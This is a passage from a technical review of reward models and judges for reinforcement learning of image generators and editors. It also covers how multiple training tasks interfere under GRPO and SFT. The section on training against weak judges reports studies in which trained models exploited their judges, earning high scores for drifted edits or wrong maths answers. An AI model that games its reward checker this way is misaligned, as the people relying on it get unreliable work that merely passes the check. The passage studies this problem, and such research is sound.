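| Editing only | 0.85 | 86.39 | 4.32 |
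| Both | 0.89 | 86.83 | 4.31 |

Training on both generation and editing came within 0.01 of the better single-task result on GenEval and ImgEdit and was slightly ahead on DPG-Bench. The joint run divided its steps between the tasks, so sharing seems to have done almost no harm. But generation and editing hardly conflict when both amount to matching a description, so this is an easier case than combining fill with removal.

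A scorer can still perform poorly when it has a good description of what to assess. When HPS was the only reward, the GenEval score fell from 0.85 to 0.76, below its level before reinforcement learning. Adding CLIP brought it back to 0.85, and using all four scorers raised it to 0.89. However, the DPG-Bench score fell from 87.22 with HPS alone to 86.83 with all four, so choosing scorers still involves a trade-off within the generation task.

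The scorers also provided little training signal when every attempt at an edit failed, because the rewards in the group were then nearly equal. To address this, Tian and colleagues trained the model to predict the description of the edited picture before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised the ImgEdit score by 0.38, compared with 0.21 without this extra stage.

The larger weakness is that the scorers cannot check whether an edit preserved the rest of the picture, because they are given the edited picture and a short text but not the original. The text "A grey cat sitting on a sofa" fits any grey cat as well as it fits the user's. Tian and colleagues show unrelated edits changing a cat's fur or the colour of a bird's feathers, and they conclude that the system needs a dedicated reward for visual consistency. That would bring back a reward specific to editing, which the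 shared design was meant to avoid.

Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?*, accept the same limit: a text can carry the main content that should survive an edit, but not exact identity or pixels. They also found that the wording of the description matters a lot. They trained FLUX.1 Kontext, an open editor, on text-to-image rewards and varied the text that the rewards used. These are the overall scores on GEdit, a public editing benchmark:

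| Text given to the rewards | GEdit overall |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5.763 |
| The editing instruction itself | 5.755 |
| Description by an ordinary vision-language model | 5.706 |
| Description by a strong commercial model | 5.517 |
| Description by a captioner trained on the rewards | 5.788 |

The strong commercial model's descriptions produced the worst editor. Ma and colleagues suggest that a description can be accurate for a human reader and still stress details that the reward model barely responds to. Their remedy is to train the captioner to write descriptions that earn high rewards, using examples from a strong model to keep them accurate.

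It isn't clear that this solved the problem. On the team's own benchmark, the score from HPSv3, one of the rewards used in training, rose from 5.27 to 14.98, while the GEdit score rose by only 0.025. By one automatic measure, the editor also followed instructions less reliably than the version trained on the raw instructions (0.704 against 0.731), though both scored higher than the untrained editor (0.631). A captioner that learns to increase the reward may do so by making high scores easier to get. UniGen-1.5 got a larger improvement from ordinary descriptions, but it used a different generator and different scorers, so the results are hard to compare.

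### Grades or comparisons?

OneReward's judge never grades a picture on its own. The Qwen-Image team, by contrast, preferred a reward model trained on grades to one trained on pairs. The score that Xu and colleagues take from the grade-trained model is the average of the five possible grades, weighted by the probability it gives to each:

$$R_\phi(x,c)=\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p_\phi(s\mid x,c)$$

If the judge gives a 10% probability to a grade of 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the score is 4.2. Xu and colleagues report that the grades led to generated images with finer texture and fewer flaws. They think this is because a grade records how good an image is, while a choice between two images records only which is better.

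The paper describes the two datasets as differing only in label format, but it also reports other differences. The prompts for the graded images came from portrait photographs. Annotators graded those images on quality and fidelity, whereas when comparing pairs they gave the highest priority to how well an image matched the text and the lowest to beauty. Either difference could affect how the generated images look, and the published evidence is a few sample images.

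GRPO also poses a problem for the proposed explanation because it normalises scores within each group. A group with grades of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 gets the same advantages as one with 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6, so the absolute quality of the images doesn't affect the update. The grades may still have helped by measuring the gaps between images more accurately, or by improving the choice of training prompts.

The experiment also does not test OneReward's design, because OneReward's judge evaluates two images together. Qwen's pairwise model was trained on pairs but scored one image at a time when used.

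A closer test points the other way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, had a judge compare every pair of images in a group and used each image's win rate as its reward:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{1}(x_i\succ x_j)$$

They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on win rates and, separately, on several scorers that grade one image at a time. On their own benchmark of how faithfully pictures follow a prompt, the generator scored 61.30 before training, 58.77 after HPS training, 63.62 after UnifiedReward training and 69.46 after win-rate training. The largest gains from win rates over UnifiedReward were in drawing legible text (47.13 against 34.44) and in prompts that need logical reasoning (44.09 against 32.05). The HPS-trained generator drifted towards oversaturated colours and the UnifiedReward-trained one towards dark pictures. The win-rate version showed neither fault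 in the samples.

Wang and colleagues attribute what they call an illusory advantage to GRPO dividing by a tiny spread in scores when a single-image scorer rates similar pictures almost equally. They point out that win rates, by contrast, spread out between 0 and 1.

But using win rates doesn't stop GRPO from making full-sized updates when images are almost identical. Four images with scores of 3.50, 3.51, 3.52 and 3.53 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a pairwise judge ranks them in the same order, their win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the advantages are exactly the same after GRPO divides by the spread of the win rates.

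So any benefit has to come from ranking the images more accurately or from evening out the gaps between them. Comparing two similar images side by side plausibly gives a more reliable ranking, as Wang and colleagues argue. But their pairwise judge was also a different model, a version of UnifiedReward that reasons before it answers, and it might have ranked the images better even if it had graded them one by one.

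Comparing images within a group also takes many more judgments than grading them. Eight images need eight grades but make 28 pairs, and asking about four criteria separately would take 112 comparisons. OneReward needs only four questions for a fill, because it compares a single policy picture with a single reference picture. But its reward then depends partly on how good the reference happens to be. A mediocre removal gets a high reward if the reference model left the whole lamp in place.

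## Do judges follow the criterion they are given?

Naming a criterion in the question helps only if the judge's answer depends on that criterion. Suppose a judge prefers image A, a beautifully lit violinist with six fingers, when asked about aesthetics. If it also prefers A when asked about structure, despite the extra finger, both answers reflect the same overall opinion.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models judge by the criterion they are given, using a benchmark of 425 prompts, each with an image, a request and two model-written answers. Annotators compared the answers on one criterion at a time, such as factuality or clarity, and produced 1,425 judgments. On 315 prompts, one answer won on some criterion and lost on another. The team then had 25 models make the same comparisons, also one criterion at a time.

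### Three measures

Let $C_x$ be the criteria for prompt $x$, $y_{x,c}$ the answer that people preferred on criterion $c$, and $\hat y_{x,c}$ the judge's choice. *Pluralistic accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the judge is right about every criterion:

$$\mathrm{PAcc}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{x,c}=y_{x,c}\ \text{for all } c\in C_x\big]$$

The other two measures use only the prompts with a conflict, $X^*$. Let $\mathcal P_x$ be the pairs of criteria on which people preferred different answers. *Trade-off sensitivity* is the share of these prompts on which the judge also gives different answers for at least one such pair, whether or not they are correct:

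$$\mathrm{TOS}=\frac{1}{|X^*|}\sum_{x\in X^*}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{x,c_i}\neq\hat y_{x,c_j}\ \text{for some }(c_i,c_j)\in\mathcal P_x\big]$$

The *conflict matching rate* is the share of all conflicting pairs on which the judge gets both criteria right:

$$\mathrm{CMR}=\frac{\text{conflicting pairs with both criteria right}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of conflicting pairs across all sets $\mathcal P_x$, so a prompt with many conflicts counts for more than a prompt with one.

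For example, suppose people prefer answer 1 for completeness and creativity, and answer 2 for factuality. Three judges could respond as follows:

| Choices for completeness, creativity, factuality | Criteria right | Trade-off detected | Conflicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 of 3 | No | 0 of 2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2 of 3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0 of 3 | Yes | 0 of 2 |

The top two judges are equally accurate, but the verdicts of one don't depend on the question. A judge that flipped a coin each time would have a trade-off sensitivity of at least 50% and a conflict matching rate of about 25%.

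### What the 25 models did

The benchmark has 299 open-ended prompts, such as requests to describe a picture, and 126 reasoning prompts, such as mathematics problems and puzzles. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Judge | Open-ended: PAcc | TOS | CMR | Reasoning: PAcc | TOS | CMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 32.78 | 64.56 | 43.11 | 53.17 | 83.49 | 65.84 |
| GPT-5 | 29.77 | 62.62 | 38.52 | 45.24 | 78.90 | 56.58 |
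| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.43 | 64.08 | 33.73 | 37.30 | 75.23 | 47.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.41 | 36.14 | 17.28 | 16.67 | 66.06 | 25.62 |
| R1-Reward-7B | 17.73 | 45.63 | 20.36 | 19.05 | 62.39 | 24.56 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 18.06 | 16.50 | 8.38 | 11.90 | 22.02 | 13.17 |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest pluralistic accuracy on both kinds of prompt, but it got every criterion right on only about a third of the open-ended ones. Much of this shortfall comes from errors adding up across criteria. Its accuracy on single criteria averaged 69.67%, and open-ended prompts have 3.3 criteria on average, so if its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on about 30% of them. The questions were also harder than usual because Xiong and colleagues had discarded every pair on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality.

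UnifiedReward-7B, which developers of image generators use as a reward model, did much worse on conflicts. It is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B tuned on overall preferences. On open-ended prompts with a conflict, it gave differing answers only 16.50% of the time, compared with 36.14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both rates are below the 50% expected from coin flips.

Its pluralistic accuracy nevertheless nearly doubled, from 9.41% to 18.06%. This is possible because 31% of the open-ended prompts have no conflict. A judge that gave the same verdict for every criterion could reach 18% by being right on 58% of those prompts, without getting any of the prompts with conflicts right.

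### Why an overall verdict can drown out the question

Suppose a training set asks about different criteria but always labels the overall winner as correct. The label $y$ then depends on the two answers $a$ and $b$ but not on the question $q$, so the prediction with the lowest loss ignores the question:

$$P(y\mid a,b,q)=P(y\mid a,b)$$

If a judge is trained only on the question "which is better?", the loss doesn't directly affect its answers to other questions. But the judge uses the same parameters for every question, so learning to recognise an overall winner can change those answers too. Xiong and colleagues likewise blame overall labels and a narrow range of question wordings.

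Image reward models show a similar effect. *Position* (2025) tested them on prompts that asked for unconventional looks. Most of the reward models chose the image that fit the prompt better less often than CLIP and BLIP, the general image-text models they were built from. The untuned models could identify the right image, so the reward models had probably learned to prefer conventional beauty.

Training on overall verdicts doesn't always have this effect. Multi-Crit includes four judges tuned this way, and the three besides UnifiedReward gained trade-off sensitivity on open-ended prompts. On reasoning prompts, all four lost sensitivity, by between 1 and 44 percentage points. Something specific to UnifiedReward's training probably made the problem much worse, but the benchmark can't show what.

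### Pictures and newer judges

Multi-Crit tests judges on text answers about images, and the models it tests date from 2025 or earlier. *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test on generated images. Its annotators wrote criteria for each pair of images, such as readable text for a poster, and then compared the images on each criterion. HPSv3, a recent version of the HPS preference predictor, agreed with people on 73.2% of overall comparisons but only 51.1% of comparisons on a single criterion. GPT-5's agreement fell from 65.5% to 58.8%.

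HPSv3 was at a disadvantage because it has no separate input for a criterion, so the team had to add the criterion to the image prompt. Their own judge, trained on labels for each criterion, reached 69.7% on single criteria and 79.1% overall. Its training data came from the same collection as the test, so familiarity with similar examples may explain part of its lead. These figures are average accuracies, which don't show how often a judge reversed its answer when two criteria conflicted.

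The best evidence on newer judges comes from text. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 23 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, four human raters agreed about every criterion, and the criteria conflicted. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders, scored helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and was told to report a conflict unless one answer was at least as good on all three and better on one. GPT-6.1-Sol reported a conflict in 29 of its 45 valid responses, Qwen3.8-27B in 10 of 46, and Qwen3.5-9B in 4 of 29.

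In nearly all the other cases, the judge scored one answer as better on some criterion and worse on none, which contradicted all four raters. Every verdict followed from the judge's scores, so the errors were in the scores. With only 23 pairs, the exact rates are uncertain, but newer models evidently still miss some conflicts that people agree on.

Clear-cut criteria are easier for judges to follow. When Pan and colleagues used criteria that a program could check, such as a correct answer or a word limit, GPT-6.1-Sol's scores showed the conflict between them in all 400 cases. But when the instructions didn't specify how to weigh the criteria, the model picked an overall winner in 176 of those cases, and in 119 it didn't state the trade-off it had assumed. A developer who asks only for an overall verdict may therefore be using weights they didn't choose.

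A judge that gives different answers to different questions may still not apply the criteria as experts do. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judges separated four criteria for text summaries about as sharply as experts did, but grouped them differently. Gemma 3's scores for coherence and fluency tended to rise together, with an agreement of 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts' scores for these two had an agreement of −0.17.

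People also let one impression affect several scores, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 language models that judged essays. After a statistical adjustment, the judges' scores for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26. One group of trained human raters showed almost no halo effect, while another showed about as much as the average judge. Labels for separate criteria may therefore contain some halo before any judge learns from them.

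### How to test OneReward's judge

OneReward's preference labels are specific to each criterion, so its judge can lower its training loss by using the criterion named in the question. Suppose A wins on aesthetics and B wins on structure. A judge that ignores the criterion gives A the same probability on both questions, so its average loss is at least 0.69, which it reaches at 50%. A judge that gives the correct answer a probability of 90% each time has a loss of 0.11. When a judge is trained on overall labels, using the criterion doesn't lower its loss.

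The judge's published accuracy, 71% to 85% depending on the task and criterion, doesn't show whether it follows the criterion it is given. If the same picture wins on both aesthetics and structure in 80% of pairs, a judge that always picked the more beautiful picture would be right 100% of the time on aesthetics and 80% on structure. Yet it would be wrong on structure in every pair where the two criteria favor different pictures. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) describes a similar problem with judges that check text against a list of requirements. Most answers meet most requirements, so a judge can score well on average and still be poor at finding the failures.

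A better test would use new pairs of pictures that people have judged on every criterion, and report the conflict matching rate on the pairs where the criteria disagree. The existing labels would provide few such pairs, because annotators marked only the best and worst of four pictures for each criterion. If the choices on two criteria were unrelated, annotators would mark the same two pictures for both only one time in six.

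The test should also include a control judge trained on the same pairs with the criterion names shuffled. If the real judge matched many more conflicts than the control, it would have learned what the names mean. To test the conflict between tasks, one could show the judge the vase and the bare wall twice, once as a fill and once as a removal, and check whether its answer reverses.

### Training against a weak judge

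A judge's errors matter more during reinforcement learning because the generator can learn to exploit them. *UniWorld-V2* (2025) trained image editors with vision-language judges of different sizes, none of which had extra training on human preferences. Each judge received the original photograph, the edited picture, the user's instruction, general rules for good editing and further rules for that type of edit. The reward was a probability-weighted average grade, like the Qwen-Image team's, but on a scale from 0 to 5.

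With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the editor learned to get high scores for pictures that had drifted from the original photograph. The judge had the original in its input, so it could in principle have penalised this. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced the problem, but with both of these judges the spread of the rewards collapsed early in training, which left the editor with little to learn from. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the spread stayed wide throughout training.

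On GEdit, Qwen-Image-Edit scored 7.54 before training, 7.66 after training with the 7-billion-parameter judge and 7.74 with the largest judge. The gains are small, and the only evidence of hacking is sample pictures and reward curves. These results fit the idea that larger judges are harder to exploit, but the experiment doesn't show which criterion the smallest judge failed to apply.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect more directly by training small language models on mathematics problems with known answers. The judges saw only the problem and the proposed solution. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for a small model's answers rose from 68% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

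Even the larger judge accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end. Judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families also varied widely in how much the model could fool them, so size was not the only factor. Testing a judge on outputs from a generator that has already trained against it would be safer than relying on the judge's size.

### Deciding what to check before scoring

A judge can miss a fault because nothing in a general question draws attention to it. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a judge that writes its own checklist for each picture:

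1. It reads the request, looks at the picture and writes a set of specific yes-or-no checks.
2. It answers each check.
3. It summarises the answers under three headings: match to the request, visual quality, and either aesthetics for a new image or consistency with the source for an edit.
4. It gives one overall score.

When the task is to remove a lamp, the judge might check whether the lamp and its shadow are gone, whether the wall continues without a seam, and whether a new object has appeared. For a fill, it could instead check whether the picture contains the requested vase.

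The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 48,000 examples of this process, which a stronger model wrote and experts reviewed. They then used about 4,000 pairs of pictures to improve its scores. The judge scored each picture eight times without seeing the other one. A score $s$ for the better picture earned a reward only if it exceeded the worse picture's average $\mu^-$ by more than a margin $m$:

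$$r=\mathbb{1}[\,s-\mu^->m\,]$$

A corresponding rule also applied to the worse picture. In the team's earlier attempt with a Bradley-Terry reward, a wider gap between the scores always increased the reward, so the scores moved towards the two ends of the scale. Here, widening the gap beyond the margin adds no reward.

On one benchmark of human preferences between generated images, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% before training to 67.9% after, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4.1 and 74.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the editing part of the same benchmark, the trained judge scored 58.2%, well below GPT-5's 73.8%. On another editing benchmark, it scored 78.6% on following instructions and 67.4% on visual consistency, slightly ahead of GPT-5 on both.

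It also worked as a reward. Training with it raised the image model BAGEL's GEdit score from 6.95 to 7.57. With another editor, it gave about the same results as a specialised judge eight times its size. By step 300, the spread of its rewards had fallen by 15%, compared with 51% for the larger judge, so smaller judges do not always lose their spread as quickly as they did in UniWorld-V2.

UniWorld-V2 found that judges can agree with people less often when they reason before scoring. Its probability-weighted score agreed with people 74.74% of the time when the judge scored directly, but only 63.40% when the judge wrote out its reasoning first. This may be because a judge that has already written that an edit is excellent puts nearly all its probability on one grade, which hides small differences between pictures. When the team instead used the single grade the judge wrote down, reasoning raised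 agreement slightly, from 60.82% to 62.37%. These judges also had no training in how to reason about edits, unlike the one Bai and colleagues built.

Written analysis can also help during training, even if the final scoring doesn't use it. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge both to rank edited pictures and to write critiques of them, then used only its ranking score. The judge was right 85.1% of the time on an editing benchmark, compared with 79.2% when it learned from rankings alone. Shuffling the critiques so that they described the wrong pictures cut this to 68.3%, so the benefit came from the critiques' information about each picture.

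Bai and colleagues' main experiments don't compare their method with a judge trained on the same pictures with a fixed checklist, so it isn't clear how much the tailored checks contributed. Their judge still combines everything into one score. If an edit removes a lamp as requested but also changes the colour of the wall, the checklist can record both facts, but the judge's training determines how much each one counts.

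## Does one task still harm another when the model knows which it has?

A perfect judge would always rank the vase above the bare wall for a fill and below it for a removal. If the generator's prompt also named the task, then in theory neither task would harm the other.

### The best policy for each condition

As in the derivation of DPO, the aim is a high reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model. That penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. For one condition $c$, the quantity to maximise is

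$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x|c)\left[r(x,c)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)}\right]$$

Now define a policy that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(x|c)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

Here $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(c)$, and putting that into the first formula gives

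$$J_c(\pi)=\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy for this condition.

Training on many requests maximizes the sum of these quantities, weighted by how often each condition occurs. The probabilities for one condition appear in only one term, so each term can reach its own maximum. If every condition belongs to a single task, no compromise between tasks is necessary, and the ratio of fills to removals in the training data doesn't change the optimum.

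Suppose the reference model draws a vase 80% of the time and a bare wall 20% of the time, whichever task the prompt names. With the earlier scores (0.9 and 0.2 as fills, 0.1 and 0.9 as removals) and $\beta=0.2$, the best policy draws the vase in 99% of fills and the wall in 93% of removals. With a stronger penalty, $\beta=0.5$, it draws the vase in 94% of fills but the wall in only 55% of removals. The unwanted vases come entirely from the reference model's tendency to draw vases, and would appear even if the training data contained no fills. Interference from other tasks is therefore only one possible reason for a generator to improve little at removal, as FLUX.1 Fill [dev] did under OneReward.

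### What the ideal case leaves out

Some requests don't identify the task. A user who masks the lamp and leaves the text box empty might want it removed or replaced with something new. If two thirds want a replacement, the average rewards are again 0.63 for the vase and 0.43 for the wall, and the best policy at $\beta=0.2$ draws a vase 92% of the time. Separate buttons for the two tasks would help, but a better judge would not.

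The derivation also assumes that we can choose the probabilities for each condition freely. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every condition, so an update that improves removals can also change fills. Developers try to limit this by making the task easy to recognise. *DreamLite* (2026), a small image model that runs on users' own devices, puts a tag for generation or editing in front of every prompt. The tag identifies the task, but the tasks still share parameters. A small network may also lack the capacity to do both tasks well.

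Finally, training ends long before the optimum. If a generator draws a bare wall in one removal out of 100, a GRPO group of eight pictures contains no wall 92% of the time, and the method has nothing good to reinforce. In *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem: tasks that lag behind need longer training, but long reinforcement learning tends to make image generators unstable. They also blame conflicting gradients for generation getting worse as editing improves, and vice versa, so they train separate experts.

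How much harm shared parameters do is an empirical question, and most of the careful measurements come from language models.

### Updates that hardly overlap

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and programming. SFT on one task lowered accuracy on the other three by an average of 5.1 percentage points, while GRPO raised it by 2.3. For example, SFT on science cut accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 10%, but GRPO on science left it at 31%.

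The team then compared the total parameter changes from each training run. Their average size was 7.4 with SFT and about 0.03 with GRPO. The cosine similarity between different tasks' changes was typically around 0.1 or more with SFT, though sometimes negative. With GRPO it was about 0.00001, roughly what two random directions in a billion-dimensional space would give.

Their explanation starts from the group average that GRPO subtracts. Let $S_k$ be the parameter change that would most quickly make output $k$ more likely, and $\bar S$ the average of these over the group. Because the advantages add up to zero, $\bar S$ drops out of the update:

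$$g=\frac1G\sum_k \hat A_k S_k=\frac1G\sum_k \hat A_k\,(S_k-\bar S)$$

A network with three parameters shows the effect. In task A, let the better output have $S=(10,1,0)$ and the worse one $(10,-1,0)$. In task B, let them have $(10,0,1)$ and $(10,0,-1)$. SFT on the better outputs pushes along $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$, which have a cosine of 0.99. GRPO, with advantages of 1 and −1, cancels the large first component that all the outputs share, so it pushes along $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which have a cosine of zero.

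Zhu and colleagues prove that the average inner product of two tasks' gradients cannot exceed the product of two numbers that measure how much $S$ varies within a group. But an inner product can be small because the gradients are small, so this bound alone doesn't show that the gradients are orthogonal. To show that, they assume that the leftover variations in different tasks are nearly unrelated, which they acknowledge isn't always true. When they merged a model trained on puzzle games such as Sudoku with one trained on mathematics, performance fell by 6.0% on the games and 4.0% on mathematics.

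The tiny cosines are also weak evidence of how one task affects another. GRPO on mathematics raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, even though the updates for the two tasks were practically orthogonal. Such an update could presumably also harm another task.

Their most relevant result for a shared generator comes from comparing one model trained on a mixture of all four tasks with separate specialists. When GRPO trained every parameter, the mixed model gained 8.9 points on average and the specialists gained 9.3. When it trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, the mixed model gained 4.1 points and the specialists gained 5.8. Mixing therefore reduced the average gain by only 0.4 points in the full model but by 1.7 in the adapter, as one would expect if capacity matters.

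### Updates that shrink

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) merged the parameters of separately trained models in pairs and measured how much performance each model lost. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B models, each trained on one of five tasks: mathematics, programming, following instructions, logic puzzles and ranking. With the TIES merging method, models trained with SFT lost 19% of their performance on average, while those trained with GRPO lost 7.1%. The gap was much smaller with simple averaging, where SFT models lost 22% and GRPO models lost 17%. On logic puzzles, even the GRPO models lost 56% when averaged.

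One of their explanations is that reinforcement learning stops pushing once a task is going well. If an answer earns 1 when it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model is right with probability $p$, the average size of GRPO's advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}|\hat A|=2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is 1 when half the answers are correct, 0.44 when 95% are and 0.20 when 99% are. SFT has no similar reduction, so it keeps updating the model on examples that the model already gets right. The total change for mathematics was 6.50 with SFT and 0.78 with GRPO. Part of that difference comes from the source of the training answers, because SFT on the model's own correct answers gave 2.36.

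Smaller updates do less damage, but two tasks' updates can be just as opposed in direction when they are small. The team's "conflict norm" multiplies two tasks' updates parameter by parameter and adds up the size of the negative products. For mathematics and programming, GRPO's smaller updates would make this measure about 90 times lower than SFT's even if both methods moved the parameters in exactly the same directions. The share of parameters that two tasks moved in opposite directions is better evidence about direction. This share was smaller in GRPO models, especially among the parameters that changed most.

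Another experiment fits the group-average explanation. Ren and colleagues set the advantage of every below-average answer to zero, so that training only reinforced good answers. The advantages then no longer add up to zero, so the shared component $\bar S$ no longer cancels. Models trained this way lost more performance when merged. The researchers themselves take this as evidence that learning from both good and bad examples helps.

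The comparison with SFT may exaggerate the benefit of reinforcement learning, because the team fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, programming and instructions before starting GRPO. This left less for the models to learn during GRPO, which probably also reduced how much they could lose when merged.

### Conflict within one training run

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and general chat, either in sequence or mixed in the same batch. They rewarded mathematics answers for being correct and used a reward model to score chat responses. During mixed training, the gradients for the two tasks often pointed in opposing directions, and the amount of conflict varied between parts of the network.

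The team's remedy, Modular Gradient Surgery, builds on the method of Yu and colleagues, which removes the conflicting part of a gradient. If the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ have a negative inner product, the method replaces $g_i$ with

$$g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

It treats $g_j$ the same way and adds the results. The modular version does this separately in each part of the network, such as one layer's attention block, instead of once for all parameters.

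For example, suppose the two tasks have gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1) in one block, and (2, 0) and (2, 0) in another. The inner products are −3 and 4, which sum to 1, so the gradients don't conflict over the whole network and global surgery leaves them unchanged. The first block then moves along (3, 2), which hurts the second task. Modular surgery changes that block's update to about (2.2, 3.7), which helps both tasks, and doesn't change the other block's update. Global surgery can also change more than it needs to, because a severe conflict in one block makes it alter the gradients in all the others.

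These are the average scores for Qwen:

| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Mixed, global surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 |
| Mixed, modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 |

The plainly mixed model scored about 2 points lower in mathematics and 10 points lower in chat than the specialists. It went through each task's data as many times as the specialist did, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the gap. Surgery closed the gap in chat completely. It took only about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run, but it requires memory for a separate gradient for each task.

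Global surgery produced most of the improvement over plain mixing, and modular surgery added little more. Averaged over all the tests, Qwen scored 40.4 with plain mixing, 44.2 with global surgery and 44.9 with modular surgery. For Llama, the scores were 25.9, 30.1 and 30.2.

The harm from mixing was also narrower than the averages suggest. Nearly all of Qwen's loss in chat came from one of the three chat tests, AlpacaEval, where the mixed model scored 26.2 and the chat specialist 57.2. On the other two, the mixed model was 2.4 points better and 1.0 point worse. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third task, Qwen scored 49.3 in chat with plain mixing, above the specialist, and modular surgery improved the overall average by only 0.4 points. For Llama, surgery still raised the three-task average from 27.3 to 32.6. A direct conflict between mathematics and chat can't easily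 explain why a third task would remove the problem in one model but not the other.

### Do the studies contradict one another?

The studies mostly measure different things. Zhu et al. and Ren et al. looked mainly at the total changes from separate training runs, whereas Cai et al. compared the gradients of two tasks at the same moment in one run. Gradients can often conflict during a run even if the total changes end up nearly orthogonal, because opposing pushes at different steps can cancel. The scores are also better evidence of harm than the cosines, because gradients can conflict harmlessly.

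Two studies got different results from training on one task after another. Zhu and colleagues trained on mathematics, science, programming and logic in turn, and accuracy on all four ended up above the starting level. When Cai and colleagues trained on mathematics after chat, the chat score fell from 47.9 to 41.0.

The choice of tasks is a likely reason. Mathematics, science, programming and logic all reward careful reasoning towards a correct answer, while chat rewards a style that a reward model scores highly. Cai and colleagues found that training on mathematics usually made the model's word choices more predictable, while training on chat made them more varied. After training on mathematics, the model had less varied output to learn from, and its chat score reached only 38.3. So "RL coexists" is a reasonable summary for similar tasks with checkable answers, but it is too broad as a general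 rule.

### How far this carries over to images

None of these language tasks are opposed in the way that fills and removals are, where a good output for one task is a bad output for the other. In the three-parameter example, suppose task B has the same two outputs as task A, the vase and the wall, but gives the higher reward to the other one. GRPO then pushes along $(0,1,0)$ for A and $(0,-1,0)$ for B, which have a cosine of −1. Subtracting the group average removes what the two outputs have in common and leaves their difference, which the tasks reward in opposite directions. The subtraction therefore doesn't prevent harm here, but the prompt still can if it makes the network use different parameters for each task.

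The two explanations also depend on the training method. OneReward uses a form of ReFL, which has no group average to subtract. The argument about shrinking updates holds for GRPO when rewards take a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1. But many image rewards are continuous scores, and GRPO's updates then stay large even when the scores differ very little. OneReward limits its updates in another way, with a cap on each criterion.

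The Tencent HY Team (2026) tested opposed image tasks directly in *HY-WU (Part I)*, though with supervised training. They trained the editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 to restore photographs and to make them look old, and in a second experiment to sharpen and to blur images. Each task had 1,000 examples, and each instruction specified which edit to make. A single adapter trained on both tasks produced a compromise in which restored photographs stayed slightly faded and aged ones didn't look old enough. Separate adapters for each task made the full change, as did a network that generated a new adapter for every request.

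This evidence is a selection of example pictures. The team gave all the methods the same training budget. If that means the same number of steps, the shared adapter had only half as many steps on each task, which could account for some of the weaker results.

They also measured gradients for 60 editing tasks in a shared adapter. In one example, gradients from samples of the same task had an average cosine of 0.56, while those from one pair of different tasks averaged −0.30. Many other pairs also conflicted. In a broader editing test, people preferred the shared adapter's pictures to the untrained editor's 51.7% of the time. Full fine-tuning, which changes far more parameters, did no better at 51.5%. The generated adapters reached 56.5%, but only 48.3% when the team shuffled them between requests. Naming the task in the instruction may therefore not be enough if the same weights have to carry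 out every instruction.

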